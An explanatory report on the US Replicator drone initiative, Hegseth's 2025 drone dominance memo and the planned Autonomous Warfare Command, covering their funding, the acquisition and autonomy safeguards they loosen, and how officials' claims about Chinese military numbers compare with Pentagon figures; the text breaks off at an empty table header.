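# Replicator and the 2025 drone dominance memo: Chinese numbers, fast fielding and the safeguards on autonomous weapons

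## The two initiatives and the normal path of a US weapon

Replicator and the drone dominance memo are US Department of Defense efforts to get large numbers of cheap drones to troops quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 and promised to field thousands of uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo, "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", on 10 July 2025, about seven weeks before that deadline. In it he loosened the rules for buying and flying small drones and told the services to equip their units with American-made ones.

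Replicator was a buying effort with a deadline, and Hicks presented it as a way to use powers Congress had already granted. Hegseth changed the department's own rules. In September 2025, President Trump gave the department a second name, the Department of War, which appears on many of its recent documents.

Hicks wanted machines that were "autonomous" and "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. She meant them to offset the mass, or advantage in numbers, of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, led the team that ran the effort. According to DIU's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), the team worked with Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, to learn which missions mattered most. It then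 surveyed what the services already had in development and scored those systems to decide which to speed up first.

The Pentagon kept most of the resulting list secret. It has confirmed a few systems, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a munition that circles until its operator has a target, and Anduril's Ghost-X, a small helicopter drone. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites one former defense official who said the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025, instead of thousands. The department has released little that would confirm or correct that account.

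### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has moved this work between offices several times since.

- August 2023: Hicks announced Replicator.
- September 2024: Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin added a second phase, Replicator 2, for defense against small drones. Hegseth moved its resources in August 2025 to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, and the Pentagon announced the first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.
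- July 2025: Hegseth signed the drone dominance memo.
- During 2025: the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator. The radio station WJBC, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, placed the group under US Special Operations Command and gave it less than two years to deliver.
- December 2025: the Pentagon announced the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion competition to buy more than 200,000 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves in hitting their targets, by 2027. An Army announcement of the same month gave about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, the figure that Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, repeats. A summary by the Royal Australian Air Force divides the labor by size, with DAWG on larger attack drones and the drone dominance effort on smaller ones.
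- June 2026: Hegseth put nearly all drone programs under one official, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems.
- September 2026: Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), with a target date of 1 October 2027, and set up a team under the name Project Agincourt to prepare it.
- November 2026: the leaders of Project Agincourt issued a one-page memo with deadlines, the last of which is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027.

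The portfolio manager answers to the deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, and controls small drones, unmanned boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems and the software that guides them. DAWG and Task Force 401 are now under that office. According to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026), the largest programs stay with the services, with the Air Force keeping its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a jet-sized drone meant to fly alongside fighters, and the Navy keeping its MQ-25 refueling drone. Hegseth had not named a director when the Pentagon published the order on 1 July.

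A combatant command ordinarily fights with whatever the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps supply, but Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have "service-like authorities" so that it could also buy its own equipment. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he chose DIU's director, Owen West, and a Navy SEAL senior chief, Max Strasiser, to lead the preparations. It remains unclear how the command's buying powers would fit with those of the portfolio manager, who already has first call on most drone purchases.

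Only Congress can create a combatant command with such powers. The Senate Armed Services Committee had a similar idea before Hegseth announced his. Its version of the annual defense policy bill would set up a robot-warfare command under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). That bill was still unfinished when West and Strasiser wrote their November memo. They wrote that if no legislation arrives, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth may therefore be able to build much of the command without a vote, though how much depends on which powers the law lets him delegate.

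### The money

Replicator was small by Pentagon standards. The Congressional Research Service gives its funding for the first three years, and Task & Purpose gives the figures for DAWG. A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $300 million | Replicator; request to shift money from other programs |
| 2024 | $200 million | Replicator; appropriation |
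| 2025 | $500 million | Replicator; request |
| 2026 | $225.9 million | DAWG; received |
| 2027 | $53.6 billion | DAWG; request |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 237, but they do not measure the same thing. The 2026 figure is what one small group received. The 2027 figure "consolidates" oversight of "all unmanned efforts", from buying drones to training crews and maintaining equipment, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, and DAWG would have up to five years to spend it. Oliverio divides the request into five parts: $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defense against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion for staff and institutions. Less than a third of the request would buy drones. Some of the increase must be spending that previously came from the services'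 own budgets, though the published figures do not show how much. DefenseScoop (2026) gives a slightly higher total, up to $54.6 billion, from a budget document on research and development. Oliverio's five parts add up to $53.6 billion, which is a reason to prefer the lower total.

Congress had not approved any of the drone money by early December 2026. The Pentagon left it out of its regular budget and put it in a separate $350 billion request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of that request under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $53.6 billion in that category. Hegseth told an Army conference in October that he was seeking "roughly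 $50 billion" through reconciliation. This is almost certainly the same money, since the $53.6 billion was in the reconciliation request from the start, though Oliverio treats it as an additional sum.

Lawmakers in both chambers resisted, including senior Republicans. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said in June that a new reconciliation bill with defense money was "not an option", according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered that the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone money. The administration had asked for $350 billion for defense, but the House passed a budget resolution with $60 billion, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare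 Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (MeriTalk, 2026).

In November the Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own draft of the regular defense bill. *Defense, 2027* offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee objected to the form of the request. It argued that one-time money does not continue when Congress funds the government with a stopgap bill, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

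By early December the two chambers had not agreed on overall spending levels, a government shutdown loomed on 11 December, and reconciliation seemed to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Democrats had also won both chambers for the Congress that sits from January, which Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) cites as another reason the defense bills are in doubt. The $53.6 billion is still only a request, and the Senate committee's $3 billion, though closer to an offer, is not law either.

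### What a drone does by itself

The word "drone" covers machines that leave very different amounts of work to a person.

A crew controls a remotely piloted drone from moment to moment. The best-known American example is the MQ-9 Reaper, whose crew sits in a ground station, steers by satellite link, watches through the aircraft's cameras and decides when to fire a missile. If the link fails, the Reaper can follow a preset route home, but nobody can use its weapons.

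A drone can also steer itself without choosing its target. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, using satellite signals and its own motion sensors to stay on course. In its basic form it cannot recognize a target, so it strikes those coordinates whether or not what the crew wanted to hit is still there.

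Israel's Harpy also selects its own target. Its crew sends it to patrol an area, where it searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter that matches its programming. People choose the area and the type of radar, but not the particular radar it attacks. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

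Many modern munitions fall between the Shahed and the Harpy. With the Switchblade 600, an operator marks a target on a screen and the munition flies itself to it. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only what an operator has selected.

The word "autonomous" is therefore a poor guide to what a program is buying. Replicator's label would fit a drone that only navigates by itself, and also one that seeks out targets on its own. "Swarming" is ambiguous too, because it means that drones coordinate with one another, and they might divide up a search area but still leave every strike to a person. Whether software chooses the targets depends on the particular system, and the Pentagon has not published enough to tell for most of Replicator.

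### How a weapon normally reaches troops

An American weapon usually has to go through six or seven steps before it reaches ordinary units, and a program office often works on several at once. Both Hicks and Hegseth wanted to shorten the usual sequence, which is described below.

A service starts by writing a requirement, a document that describes something its troops cannot do and what a weapon would need to do to fix that. This step should catch impressive weapons that no unit needs or that another service already owns. A joint council of senior officers also used to check many of these documents, but Hegseth ordered an end to most of that checking in August 2025.

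The weapon then needs a budget line. The services plan their spending about two years ahead, and Congress must approve the money. This process is slow, but it prevents the department from committing the country to weapons that Congress has not agreed to fund. It also exposes programs that have money for a prototype but none set aside for production, a gap so common that people in the business call it the "valley of death". A service that cannot wait may ask to shift money from something else, as the Pentagon did for Replicator in fiscal 2023.

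Once a program has funding, contracting officers choose a maker, normally by competition. For larger programs, a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides at set points whether the weapon may move to the next stage. These steps are meant to catch inflated prices, companies that cannot deliver, and designs that enter production before they are ready. For these small drones, Hegseth has given the milestone decision to the new portfolio manager, who can also stop any system from being fielded, according to Military Times. The official under the strongest orders to move quickly therefore also holds one of the main powers to delay or stop a weapon.

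Safety certification covers several separate approvals. Explosives specialists check the warhead and fuze, airworthiness officials check the aircraft, and others check its radio frequencies and its resistance to hacking. The reviews are meant to prevent munitions from exploding while soldiers handle them, drones from falling on friendly troops, and control links from jamming nearby units. Each service has tended to run its own reviews, sometimes on equipment that another service has already passed. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth barred repeat reviews unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

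In the weapons legal review, military lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes suffering out of proportion to its military use, and whether its users can aim it at a lawful target. The review is meant to stop weapons that would be illegal however carefully troops used them. Commanders and their legal advisers judge whether a particular strike is lawful. The September 2026 memo sets a target of 10 days for reviewing counter-drone weapons, starting when the lawyers have the information they need.

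In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, with bad weather, jamming and an opponent who fights back. The tests are meant to find problems that a maker's demonstration, with its own engineers at the controls, cannot reveal, such as how the weapon performs when a tired 20-year-old uses it after a week's training. The services run most of these tests. For major programs, Congress also requires oversight by an independent Pentagon office, which Hegseth cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in mid-2026 that the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track buying route, Military Times reported.

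Under Directive 3000.09, some autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. The review is meant to catch weapons that might attack unintended targets or that their operators could not stop. A new version of the Reaper would not need this approval, because its crew picks every target, but an American weapon built to work like the Harpy probably would.

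## What officials said about China

Hicks named China as the reason for Replicator in the speech that announced it. When Hegseth loosened the rules for small drones two years later, he wrote about the war in Ukraine and "adversaries" he did not name. Both argued that the United States had too few cheap weapons and took too long to buy them. But they gave different accounts of who was ahead, and Hegseth went much further in treating caution as a danger.

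### Hicks's two speeches in 2023

On 28 August 2023 Hicks told a defense industry conference in Washington that China's "biggest advantage" was its mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The United States would counter it "with mass of our own", she said, according to Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023). Press accounts of the speech give no figures for the ships, missiles or people. The only number she offered was the "multiple thousands" of American systems she wanted to field.

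Her stated aim was deterrence. She wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day". She mentioned 2027, 2035 and 2049, which Beijing has set as milestones for its military. The War Zone (2023) pointed out that a two-year deadline would deliver the drones at about the time many people expected China to move against Taiwan.

Hicks also said that American strategies had rarely relied on matching an enemy "ship for ship or shot for shot". She said the new systems would be harder to plan for, hit and beat than China's, which implies that the United States would not need to equal Chinese totals. She cited Starlink satellites, Switchblade munitions and commercial satellite pictures in Ukraine as evidence that commercial technology could help a defender. Ukraine was therefore part of the case for cheap weapons from the start, as a sign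 that the method could work, while China was the reason to use it.

In a second speech on 6 September, Hicks said the urgency came from competition with China, which had spent 20 years building a military designed to blunt American advantages. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she promised to use existing money and legal powers, and said the name "Replicator" also referred to a way of working that the department could copy for other weapons. By November the department's news service was stating as fact that China has more ships, missiles and forces than the United States, again without figures (Garamone, 2023, *Hicks*).

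Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, write in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026) that the two speeches were halves of one text, which they split because the first draft had grown too long. Her team worked with intelligence experts on language that would suit American purposes with several audiences, including the PLA. They thought that announcing the goal and the deadline would help deter China, but that revealing the details would help it steal or counter the weapons. A few days after the first speech, Chinese state television ran a segment about a "Replicator" plan against China, with a hologram of Hicks in the studio. Because her public wording was partly a message to Beijing, it is weaker evidence of what officials privately believed than an internal assessment would be.

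Hicks and Sherman describe a second motive. In June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that Hicks push the department to deliver one ambitious capability quickly, to force a wider change in how it buys weapons. An early name for the plan was "Trojan Horse". Hicks chose autonomous drones from among several candidates only after that, partly because she thought the services had neglected them for decades. This suggests that the wish to fix the buying system came before the decision to buy drones, though competition with the PLA made both seem urgent. Both writers have an interest in how people remember Replicator, but this account does not obviously flatter them.

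### The House hearing

*Can It Work?* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024) is the record of a hearing on 19 October 2023, at which a House subcommittee questioned three outside experts and no Pentagon officials about Replicator. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican in the chair, accepted Hicks's premise that China had the advantage in numbers, and called "sheer mass" its greatest asymmetric advantage. He wanted Replicator to succeed to help deter a war over Taiwan. But he said he would have chosen long-range missiles for an 18-month crash program, and he worried that Replicator, with no new money, would take funds from munitions.

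Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, criticized the reasoning. He said a war over Taiwan would take place close to China, where China could produce targets for less than the United States would spend to hit them. If the plan was to match mass with mass, Washington had "probably picked the wrong adversary". He wanted the drones to give commanders new and unpredictable ways to fight. Hicks and Sherman later denied that she had ever thought numbers alone would be enough, so the two sides disagreed less than the slogan suggested.

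Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security defended the emphasis on numbers. He said Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial ones, and that casualties on the Ukrainian scale would within months leave the US Army unable to fight. He and William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute agreed that the buying system was too slow. Scharre said the average major program takes 11 years from its start to first use, and Greenwalt said the decision and funding that come before the start add nearly eight more.

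### The order and the memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14307, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", on 6 June 2025. Hegseth summarizes it in his memo as requiring the department to buy low-cost, American-made drones to benefit both the troops and American industry. An Alaska Native News account of the resulting program similarly describes an "urgent need" for American-made drones. Neither summary mentions China or gives a quantity, and both make the order sound like industrial policy, with the military as the buyer.

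Hegseth opened the memo of 10 July by writing that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and that US adversaries "collectively produce millions of cheap drones each year." The previous administration, he wrote, had meanwhile "deployed red tape". The cover text of the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) does not name China.

Hegseth's figure is hard to use as a measure of China because "collectively" makes it a total for several countries, and he gave no breakdown. He also did not separate military drones from civilian ones, or drones that could reach American forces from those that could not. Hicks, by contrast, had been talking about the ships, missiles and people that China could bring to a war. The memo gave a yearly rate, but Hegseth gave a running total in an accompanying video. *Hegseth Moves to ‘Unleash’ U.S. Drone Dominance*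 (2025), a report by NGAUS, the National Guard's association, quotes him as saying that adversaries "have produced" millions of cheap drones. Hegseth did not name the adversaries, but news reports did. Flying, an aviation magazine, listed Russia, Iran and China.

The attachment, which contains the instructions, gives the Indo-Pacific priority twice. Every squad is to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with combat units in the Indo-Pacific getting them first. The services must also set up experimental drone units, again giving priority to Indo-Pacific Command's forces.

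China is the most likely reason that forces in the Indo-Pacific get the drones first. It is the strongest potential opponent in the region, and Replicator was also meant for forces there. But North Korea is in the region too, and the order of delivery doesn't show why the department needs the drones. Hegseth did not base his case on Chinese numbers, even in the memo's six-page attachment. He wrote only that "Our adversaries have a head start" in small drones and that the United States would dominate the field by the end of 2027. He also tied the purchases to the department's 2025 interim strategic guidance, but he did not repeat in the memo anything the guidance may say about China.

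China also appears in the attachment as a supplier. Hegseth allowed commanders to buy the "absolute minimum" of drones and parts from "covered" foreign entities, for purposes such as research and training, and called such equipment "untrustworthy". The term "covered" comes from laws that mainly restrict Chinese drones. The 2023 law he cites to define a covered country lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The worry here is that Chinese parts could send data to China or leave American units dependent on a rival's factories.

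### From Ukraine to Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth used the same language when the Drone Dominance Program began in December 2025. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, he said the department had budgeted for quality over quantity for 30 years and got what it needed, but now faced an "era of cheap, disposable battlefield drones". He said the United States could not afford to shoot down cheap drones with $2 million missiles. That is a good reason to buy cheaper interceptors but a weaker one to buy 200,000 attack drones, unless those destroy the enemy's drones or launchers before the enemy can use them.

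Owen West, the point of contact listed in the July memo, spoke for the program in June 2026 as director of DIU. He said that "our adversaries" were scaling up their drone technology, tactics and industries "at an alarming rate", but he did not name a country or say what the rate was.

The most specific claims about China in this period came from Congress and concerned trade. A speaker at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) on 3 March said that Beijing had used tens of billions of dollars in subsidies, along with predatory pricing, to take more than 90 percent of the world market for non-military small drones. The speaker said that, as a result, American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much. This is a clearer case against China than anything in the memo, but a country can dominate the market for camera drones without having a larger armed force.

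Hegseth announced AutoWarCom at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, and he attributed the spread of low-cost precision weapons to cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said. He did not mention China in the remarks quoted by Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Reuters reporter mentioned China's rivalry with the United States over AI and the estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

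Officials were already citing Ukraine before 2025. In December 2024 Hicks told an audience in London that the war offered "a window into how future wars will be waged", as Joseph Clark (2024) reported in *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*. In testimony to the House, the Defense Innovation Unit said that its staff were collecting lessons from Ukraine for use in the Indo-Pacific, the Middle East and the United States. Hegseth's 2025 memo opened with the war, which had previously been supporting evidence, and left the Chinese military out of its argument.

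The officials' references to Iran are less direct. The complaint about $2 million missiles implies it, since American warships had fired costly interceptors at drones launched by Yemen's Houthis, whom Iran arms. Hicks and Sherman write that Iran, Russia and Ukraine now routinely make tens of thousands of cheap drones a month, whereas in the summer of 2023 they had only begun to scale up. A speaker in 2025 could therefore cite examples from outside China that Hicks had lacked.

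| Text | Does the speaker or writer name China? | Quantity cited | Action called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, 28 August 2023 | Yes | "More ships. More missiles. More people." | Field thousands of autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months |
| Hicks, 6 September 2023 | Yes | China's advantage in ships, missiles and forces | Use existing money and powers, then copy the method |
| House hearing, October 2023 | Yes | "Sheer mass"; 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost a month | Move faster, without draining munitions budgets |
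| Executive Order 14307, June 2025 | Not in the summaries above | None in the summaries | Buy low-cost American drones |
| Memo, cover text, July 2025 | No | Most casualties in Ukraine; "millions" of drones a year | Drop restrictive policies and let units buy and fly drones |
| Memo, attachment | No, but Indo-Pacific units come first | None; adversaries have a "head start" | Drones for every squad by the end of 2026 |
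| Hegseth's video, July 2025 | Not in the published quotations | "Millions of cheap drones" | Put drones into combat training |
| Drone Dominance Program, 2025–26 | Not in the published quotations | $2 million missiles against cheap drones | Buy more than 200,000 attack drones by 2027 |
| AutoWarCom speech, September 2026 | Not in the lines Reuters quoted | None | Create a command for autonomous weapons |

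### The argument, step by step

Together, these officials argued that China has an advantage in numbers and that closing the gap is urgent. In their view, cheap systems can close it, but the normal way of buying weapons is too slow to supply them, and delay is riskier than making mistakes.

| Text | A rival has more | The gap is urgent | Cheap systems close it | Normal buying is too slow | Delay is riskier than error |
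|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks's speeches | Yes: China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hinted |
| House hearing | Yes: China | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Order 14307, as summarized | No | Yes | Implied | No | No |
| Memo, cover text | Yes: "adversaries" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memo, attachment | Yes: "adversaries" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hinted |
| Hegseth's video | Yes: "adversaries" | Implied | Implied | Yes | Hinted |
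| Drone Dominance Program | Implied: "adversaries" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoWarCom speech | No | Yes | Implied | Yes | No |

The complaint that the Pentagon buys too slowly has the widest support, and it does not depend on the strength of China's navy. In a speech at the National War College in late 2025, Hegseth described a dangerous adversary, which he said was not the Soviet Union or the Chinese Communist Party but "the Pentagon bureaucracy", according to Wichita Liberty's *Pentagon Transformation*. He told the audience that he had taken the passage almost word for word from a speech that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave on 10 September 2001, according to the transcript, Rev's *Hegseth at National War College* (2025). The charge may well be true, but because Rumsfeld made it 24 years earlier, it cannot by itself show that the situation was more urgent in 2025 than in 2001.

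The third step depends on what an official means by "more." If the problem is that adversaries make more small drones, making more of them is at least a direct reply. If the problem is Chinese ships and missiles, someone has to show that cheap drones can find, reach and damage them. Casualties in Ukraine show that small drones kill soldiers along a land front, but not what the same drones would do to a fleet, and Hegseth did not claim that they did.

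An official stated the last step outright only in the memo. Hicks had conceded in 2023 that Replicator was "not without risk", apparently meaning that the Pentagon might miss its target. Hegseth wrote that drone technology was advancing so fast that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". Only this step would justify loosening rules, because even if the other four were true, the department could still have good reason to test its weapons thoroughly.

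There is a serious precedent for fielding weapons quickly. As defense secretary, Robert Gates forced through a crash program to buy armored trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan, by his own account without the support of a single senior official. Casualties in the trucks were about 75 percent lower than in the Humvees they replaced, so every month of delay would have meant more deaths. Hicks and Sherman also cite the program, but they add that the trucks used only proven technology. The case for haste is strongest for a simple drone that costs about as much as a shell and that troops can try out on a range. It gets weaker as the software does more, because an error may then mean a strike on the wrong people, and Hegseth gave no estimate of that harm to weigh against the harm of waiting.

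### Promises about safeguards

Hicks paired her call for speed with assurances. In the first speech, she said the department would develop and field Replicator in line with its "responsible and ethical approach" to AI and autonomous systems. In the second, she said more bluntly, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*.

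Hicks's sentence does not rule out weapons that pick their own targets, because a commander who launches one can still be responsible for what it hits. Directive 3000.09 does not ban them either. Hicks also wanted systems that would keep working when an enemy jams their communications. An operator cannot approve a target after the link fails, so either a person chooses the target beforehand or the software chooses it afterward. At the October hearing Clark warned that the department's new autonomy rules would force Replicator to design complicated controls so that operators could decide on lethal force, which he called "not trivial".

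Hicks also said in her September speech that "attritable autonomy" and weapons were "not synonymous". Public Citizen (2024) and 13 other campaign groups quoted that line in a letter to her the following March, called it ambiguous and asked the department to state that Replicator would not use autonomous weapons. Other critics doubted that the software could be ready in time. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) quoted an executive at Shield AI, a drone company, who thought that trustworthy software for the Air Force's jet-sized drones was still years away.

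In the memo, Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09 or repeat Hicks's assurance about human responsibility. Colonels and Navy captains may test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal and only in controlled environments, and small drones that units buy on their own authority must stay off the department's networks. Most of his other safeguards concern foreign parts and data. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hinder lethality. Read literally, that could include the directive, which is the department's own policy, but he probably meant the buying rules, because the two documents he rescinded both concern the purchase and operation of small drones.

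## Chinese forces and drone output in figures

In August 2023 Hicks said that China had more ships, missiles and people than the United States, but she gave no numbers. Congress requires the Pentagon to report such numbers every year, in what most people call the China Military Power Report. The latest edition when she spoke, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2022), had come out in November 2022 with figures up to the end of 2021. The next edition came out in October 2023. She presumably saw newer classified estimates, but outsiders had to check her claim against figures that were 20 months old.

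### Ships, missiles and people

The claim is easiest to confirm for ships. The Pentagon counted about 340 Chinese ships and submarines, about 125 of them major warships, and called the navy the largest in the world by number. The US Navy had 293, according to Radio Free Asia's *Pentagon*, a news report on the October 2023 edition of the Pentagon's report. China's navy passed the American one in number of ships sometime between 2015 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025).

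Hicks's claim is harder to check for missiles, because the summary of the 2022 edition mostly covers what the missile force was doing and building. China launched about 135 ballistic missiles for testing and training in 2021, more than the rest of the world combined, excluding launches in war zones. It was also digging three fields with at least 300 new silos for intercontinental missiles. Launches show how much a force trains, and silos show how many missiles it could one day base there, but neither shows how many missiles it has. *The Pentagon's 2022 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2022) gives the Pentagon's total for China's intercontinental missiles as 300, double the year before, while the number of launchers had tripled. The United States had about 400 in its silos, so Hicks's claim was wrong for the longest-range land-based missiles.

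She was probably thinking of conventional missiles with shorter ranges. A 1987 treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having land-based missiles that fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and Washington left it only in 2019. China, which never signed the treaty, built these missiles in large numbers and had a huge lead in that class. But the United States keeps most of its conventional missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and it does not publish complete totals for them, so nobody outside government can say which country had more missiles overall.

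The claim that China has more people in its military was true. The PLA has about 2 million people on active duty, against about 1.3 million in the US armed forces. The Pentagon counted about 975,000 active-duty soldiers in the combat units of China's army alone, which excludes the navy, air force, missile force, schools and headquarters. This part of the claim matters least for Taiwan, since China can only use the soldiers it can carry across about 110 miles of water and keep supplied.

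Hicks left aircraft off her list. The Pentagon credited China with more than 2,800 aircraft, about 2,250 of them combat aircraft, and ranked its air arm third in the world, below the American one. The total excluded trainers and drones, so the main official count of Chinese aircraft that was public when Hicks announced a drone program had no figure for drones.

### What the newer editions add

The Pentagon has since raised its count of Chinese ships but slightly lowered its forecasts. The table combines the counts of ships in service that Radio Free Asia and 19FortyFive reported with forecasts from the Australian Naval Institute (2022) and Naval News' *Pentagon assesses the PLA Navy’s modernization and growing aggression*.

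| Edition | Ships and submarines counted | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | About 340 | 400 | 440 |
| October 2023 | Over 370 | 395 | 435 |
| December 2024 | Over 370 | | |

The Cipher Brief later gave a figure of 425 Chinese ships for 2030, against fewer than 300 American ones. The forecasts differ little, but officials and journalists often quote them as if they described the present fleet. If the 2024 count was still in the 370s, China would have had to add about 20 ships in a year to reach the 2025 forecast.

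The newest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), was published on 23 December 2025 and mainly covers 2024. The Pentagon expects China to meet its goal of building six more aircraft carriers by 2035, for a total of nine. One of the current three, the Fujian, began sea trials only in May 2024. The United States has 11 carriers, according to NGAUS's *China Report*. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, also highlights the confirmation that the first submarine of China's new Zhou class sank at the pier while preparing for its trials.

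The Pentagon now says more about the range of China's missiles. It lists conventional missiles that can hit ships at 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers (the DF-17 and DF-21), at 3,000 to 4,000 (the DF-26) and at 5,000 to 8,000 (the DF-27). Erickson points out that the DF-27, at its longest range, could reach Hawaii, Alaska and part of the mainland United States. The Pentagon wrote that such strikes could seriously disrupt US forces "in sufficient volume". Hicks assumed in her slogan that China has that volume, but the ranges don't show how many missiles it could fire.

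China's nuclear warheads remained in the low 600s, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that production had slowed from the roughly 100 a year that the Pentagon had estimated since 2020. The American stockpile is about six times as large. The newspaper also found the Pentagon's report milder in tone than recent editions, with more about President Trump's efforts to steady relations with Beijing. The wording is likely to shift with the administration, so the counts deserve more weight when comparing editions.

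Estimates of China's military spending also vary. China announced a defense budget of about $231 billion for 2024. The Pentagon estimates the true total at $304 billion to $377 billion, because the announced figure leaves out items such as some research, the paramilitary police and veterans' affairs. By either figure, China ranks second to the United States. But in December 2026, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026), a Washington defense consultancy concluded that China now spends more than the United States on equipment. Both findings could be correct, since the United States spends a great deal on pay, health care and upkeep. Such comparisons also tend to depend on how analysts convert Chinese prices into dollars, so the consultancy's result is a rough estimate.

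### One fleet, three rankings

Erickson (2023), a scholar of the Chinese navy, explains that the US Navy must use the same rules to count China's "battle force" as it uses to count its own. The two totals are therefore comparable as counts of hulls. The rules leave out dozens of small Chinese boats that carry anti-ship missiles, so the count does not inflate the size of China's fleet.

Each ship counts as one in fleet totals, whatever its size. In 2021 the Chinese navy transferred 22 small corvettes to the coast guard, and the Pentagon reported that the navy's battle force shrank as a result. The ships remained in Chinese service and could still have obstructed an American or Philippine vessel. By weight the change was trivial. A corvette of that type displaces about 1,500 tons and an American Nimitz-class carrier about 100,000, so one carrier weighs about as much as 66 of them.

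The US fleet still has more total tonnage than China's. Carriers account for a large part of the gap, since the 11 American ones displace about 1.1 million tons in total and China's three a little over 200,000. Tonnage indicates reasonably well how far ships can sail and how long they can stay there, but it is a poor guide to a fight near the Chinese coast, where China's ships need less fuel and can shelter under land-based aircraft and missiles.

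Analysts measure firepower by counting vertical launch cells, the tubes in a warship's deck that fire missiles. An American Arleigh Burke destroyer has 90 or 96, and the Navy has more than 70 of these ships. China's comparable Type 052D has 64, and its most common frigate has 32. In the mid-2020s, the American surface fleet had about 8,000 cells and the Chinese about 4,000, according to a rough class-by-class sum of published specifications. Chomsky, in *U.S. Navy faces growing shipbuilding and fleet expansion challenge*, treats this as one of the clearest signs of the changing balance, because the American lead used to be far larger.

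| Measure | China | United States | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
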